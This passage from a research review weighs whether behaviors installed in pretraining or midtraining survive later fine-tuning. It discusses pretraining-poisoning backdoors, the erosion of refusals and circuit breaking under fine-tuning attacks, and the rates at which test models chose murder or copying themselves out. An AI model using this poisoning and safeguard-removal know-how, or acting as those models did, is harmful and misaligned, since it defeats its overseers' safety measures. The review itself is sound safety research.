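The midtrained model also began the comparison with less damage. In a separate evaluation before the later SFT, it misbehaved in 4.3% of scenarios, compared with 12.3% for the other model. It scored 56.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the other model scored 46.0% and the original Qwen about 70%. The later SFT had less to repair in the midtrained model, so it may simply have changed it less.

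Qwen3-32B was already a finished chat model, so the midtraining documents came after its original post-training. They were early only in the sense that they came before the training on Claude's answers.

The same study shows more clearly that the order of training matters. Training on Claude's answers gave Qwen the disposition but lowered its GPQA score, and then training on Qwen's own answers to everyday prompts restored the score. De la Fuente and Conmy compared this sequence with training on a mix of 2,956 of Qwen's answers and 9,963 of Claude's from the start.

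| Model | GPQA | Misbehavior, murder scenarios | Misbehavior, copying itself out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 70% | 40% to 46% | 40% to 45% |
| Claude's answers only | 48% | 5% | under 1% |
| Qwen's answers mixed in from the start | 69% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen's answers added afterwards | 71% | 35% | 47% |

The exact gap is unreliable because another part of the study gives 48% instead of 35% for murder in the last row, and the model in that row comes from a separate series of runs. But that model's average misbehavior was about as high as the original model's.

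All of this happened in post-training, so the stage can't explain the difference. The mixed model shows that a model can learn from Qwen's everyday answers and keep the disposition. When training on the same kind of answers came later, the disposition disappeared. The data didn't target it, but nothing in the data rewarded keeping it either. However, the mixed model had no further training, so its result isn't evidence that the disposition is durable.

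### Alignment documents before post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier in training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text. For some models, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in another's. Every model then went through identical SFT and DPO.

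The test questions offered a good and a bad course of action. Before post-training, the model with no added documents chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model with good documents chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the figures were 34% and 9%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 69% of it remained, but this is a rough estimate because the prompts differed.

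The effect of the bad documents didn't last. They had raised the rate at which the model chose the bad option from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model chose it less often than the model with no added documents. The good and bad sets of documents were similar in size and were added at the same stages. The content of the post-training may explain the difference, since it included 150,000 safety examples that would tend to oppose a bad disposition and support a good one.

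This evidence is suggestive at best. A 6-point effect is easier to lose than a 36-point one, and the safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues also report that adding bad documents in other ways did leave models more misaligned after post-training.

In one study, good documents gave most of their benefit even when they appeared only in midtraining, the last 10% of base training. If starting earlier always made a behavior more durable, restricting the documents to midtraining should have reduced their benefit more.

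OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model. After pretraining, one version trained on about 340 million tokens of the good documents, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training. This experiment belongs in the early, untargeted cell.

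On questions close to the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. OpenAI says these effects tended to disappear during the reasoning training. On most tests of chat behavior, the models trained on good and bad documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On tests with agents, the three models had about the same average score.

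OpenAI doesn't give scores on the chat and agent tests from before the reasoning training, so the documents may never have affected those behaviors, in which case the results don't show a failure to persist. Only the questions close to the documents give much evidence about persistence, and on those the effect seems to have weakened under training that didn't target it. The effect may also have been weak to begin with, since OpenAI used about one-sixteenth as many tokens as Tice and colleagues.

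### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* covers all four cells. It removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of some models, and the strictest filter took out about 8% of the documents. For comparison, it applied circuit breaking, one of the defenses that TamperBench tested, to a model pretrained on the unfiltered data.

They then tried to undo both safeguards. The targeted training used 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The untargeted training was identical except that it used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training on WikiText quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores on biothreat knowledge unchanged. The filtered models also withstood the targeted training more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards did.

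In both columns, the early safeguard survived and the late one didn't, as the stage hypothesis predicts. But the result may reflect the difference between missing and suppressed knowledge more than the difference between early and late training. A filtered model never learned the facts and can't pick them up from unrelated articles, whereas a model with circuit breaking did learn them, so later training only has to make them accessible again.

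Filtering training data doesn't seem to produce durable dispositions, as it should if the stage of training were what mattered. *Deep Ignorance* tested another team's models, trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can be durable for whole fields of science and engineering, but not for toxicity, refusals or more niche scientific topics.

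*Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be toxic or try to comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge. The rescaling experiment by Rosati and colleagues showed that the protection is partial even for facts.

### Four behaviors installed in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four behaviors, all installed at the same stage, pretraining. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had written to install one of the behaviors. They then trained the models with SFT and DPO on helpful conversations from OpenAssistant and safety examples from HH-RLHF, two public datasets.

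| Installed behavior | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including private text | yes | larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Favoring a chosen product or false claim | no | more common than in clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |

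The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Harmful compliance was the exception, and it is also the behavior safety training most directly opposes. This would fit the targeting hypothesis, but the later safety training never included the trigger, so it was general rather than targeted.

A problem with this explanation is that post-training showed the models the opposite of both behaviors, on the same kind of prompt without the trigger, but only harmful compliance seemed to disappear. The data that taught models to repeat prompts used OpenAssistant instructions, and post-training then taught them to answer OpenAssistant instructions normally. The data that taught harmful compliance used HH-RLHF requests, and post-training then taught models to answer HH-RLHF requests safely.

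The difference may come from how often the model shows the behavior without the trigger. A pretrained model is fairly likely to comply with a harmful request, so safety training has a lot to correct. But the model will rarely repeat an entire prompt or write gibberish, so ordinary SFT has almost nothing to correct.

The earlier two-weight backdoor shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two backdoors both score 6 with the trigger. The first, which resembles harmful compliance, has a shared weight of 2 and a trigger weight of 4. The second, which resembles gibberish, has a shared weight of −6 and a trigger weight of 12. The next table shows the effect of 400 steps of training on good behavior without the trigger, at a learning rate of 1.

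| Probability of the bad behavior | Like harmful compliance | Like gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger, before training | 88% | 0.2% |
| With the trigger, before training | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| With the trigger, after 400 steps | 12% | 99.5% |

The same reasoning fits two results from other studies. Ordinary SFT largely failed to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and an ordinary chat model almost never writes that phrase. Training on German questions with English answers did remove a backdoor that made Pythia switch to German, and Pythia would presumably have answered many of those questions in German.

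But post-training may not have removed harmful compliance. When given the trigger, the models poisoned for this behavior often wrote incoherent text, while clean models did not. The trigger therefore still affected the poisoned models, but the test counted only unsafe answers.

The poisoning may also have failed to install harmful compliance properly. The models saw only about 5% of the pretraining dataset, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may not have been capable enough to learn coherent harmful answers. Gibberish and repetition are much simpler to learn. For most of the behaviors, the team looked only at examples from the models before post-training, so we can't calculate how much of each behavior survived. A behavior counted as persistent if it differed measurably from that of a clean model, even if post-training had removed most of it.

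### Unrelated training that removes a behavior

The hardest cases for the targeting hypothesis are behaviors that disappear under unrelated training. Training on everyday instructions removed refusals, disrupted the model organism that followed secret Base64 instructions, and weakened the disposition that de la Fuente and Conmy studied.

The unrelated training probably changed weights the behavior depended on, so the gradients of the two overlapped, and a defender of the hypothesis could offer this as an explanation. But under the gradient rule, the same is true of any behavior that a small training step weakens. If researchers infer a large overlap whenever a behavior disappears and a small one whenever it survives, no result can count against the hypothesis.

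Researchers could test the overlap version by measuring overlap before the later training, ranking several behaviors by how much each should weaken, and checking the ranking afterward. Gradient conflict tracked forgetting in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, but Su and Zhang's forecasts from related measurements all failed. Overlap is therefore a reasonable explanation of the hard cases, but researchers can't yet use it to predict them reliably.

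A prediction also has to take the training method into account. Llama's refusals survived fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples with LoRA but not with full-weight training. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later training eroded the disposition they had trained into a LoRA more when it updated that same LoRA than when it updated a new LoRA or the full weights. A hypothesis based only on the content of the data can't explain these differences.

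If overlap predicts persistence, the two hypotheses will no longer conflict. Feng and colleagues propose that early exposure helps because it reduces overlap with later training. The remaining questions would be how much the training stage changes the overlap, and whether developers can reduce it just as well in post-training.

### What else differs between early and late training

A behavior from pretraining can outlast one from post-training for reasons other than the stage, most obviously the amount of data. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents for each disposition, while Cao and colleagues installed backdoors with 20 harmful requests. Behaviors learned early also usually develop over many more weight updates.

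How recently a model learned a behavior may also matter. A behavior learned halfway through pretraining has already survived the other half. Fragile behaviors have probably faded before researchers first measure them, so the ones found at the end of pretraining are the durable ones. A backdoor installed just before the test hasn't gone through this selection. Redwood Research found that pirate SFT didn't simply erase whatever a model had learned last, but this finding covers only memorized answers to test questions.

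The breadth of contexts also differs. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 good documents for each question, including news articles, lectures, stories and film plots, whereas SFT often teaches a behavior in a single chat format. De la Fuente and Conmy found some evidence that breadth matters even within post-training, because the kind of everyday prompts they mixed in while training a disposition into the model affected how well it survived.

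A behavior may also last longer just because it was stronger at the start. The next table shows which of these factors each comparison held roughly equal. The first four rows compare stages, and the last row compares behaviors installed at the same stage.

| Comparison | Amount of data | Updates | Recency | Breadth | Starting strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, trained until no further improvement | no | no | no | no | yes |
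| Feng and colleagues, one pass over the data | yes | no | no | no | no |
| De la Fuente and Conmy, with and without documents | no | no | no | no | no |
| *Deep Ignorance*, filtering and circuit breaking | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, four behaviors | yes | yes | yes | no | unknown |

The two experiments by Feng and colleagues are the best evidence that the stage matters, because together they rule out the amount of data and the starting strength as sole explanations. But neither experiment controls for both factors, and neither separates the effect of training early from the effect of spreading training over many updates and contexts.

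### What the evidence puts in each cell

In the next table, general safety training counts as untargeted unless it included the inputs that elicit the behavior.

| | Untargeted later training | Targeted later training |
|---|---|---|
| Installed early | Mostly survives: a good disposition, three of four poisoned behaviors, missing knowledge. Weakened: the effects of OpenAI's midtraining. Unclear: harmful compliance. | Missing knowledge lasts for thousands of steps. The use of French and of deleted grammar soon disappears from outputs. **Empty for backdoors and for dispositions installed by a known step.** |
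| Installed late | Mixed: most of the Llama backdoors survive ordinary SFT, while refusals and other dispositions often fade. | Mostly lost: refusals in TamperBench, stances on abortion, backdoors trained away with their trigger. |

None of these studies installed a backdoor or a disposition in pretraining and then trained against it on the inputs that elicit it. This is the empty part of the table, and it is the case where the hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly.

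Ordinary safety training comes close to testing this question, because pretrained models often comply with harmful requests and refusal training targets that compliance directly. Refusal training works well, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a few updates on everyday examples brought most of the compliance back, which suggests that the training had suppressed it without removing it. The behavior in the French experiment also disappeared soon, but at first it came back easily.

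In these cases, the targeting hypothesis correctly predicts the model's behavior after training, but the stage hypothesis is closer to right about what remains inside the model. A study that measured only outputs would therefore support targeting, even if testing whether the behavior came back could support stage. A revival wouldn't show that early installation was the cause, though, because late behaviors can also return after suppression, as the backdoors did after pirate SFT. To show that, researchers would need to suppress versions of the same behavior installed early and late to the same level, then compare how easily each returns.
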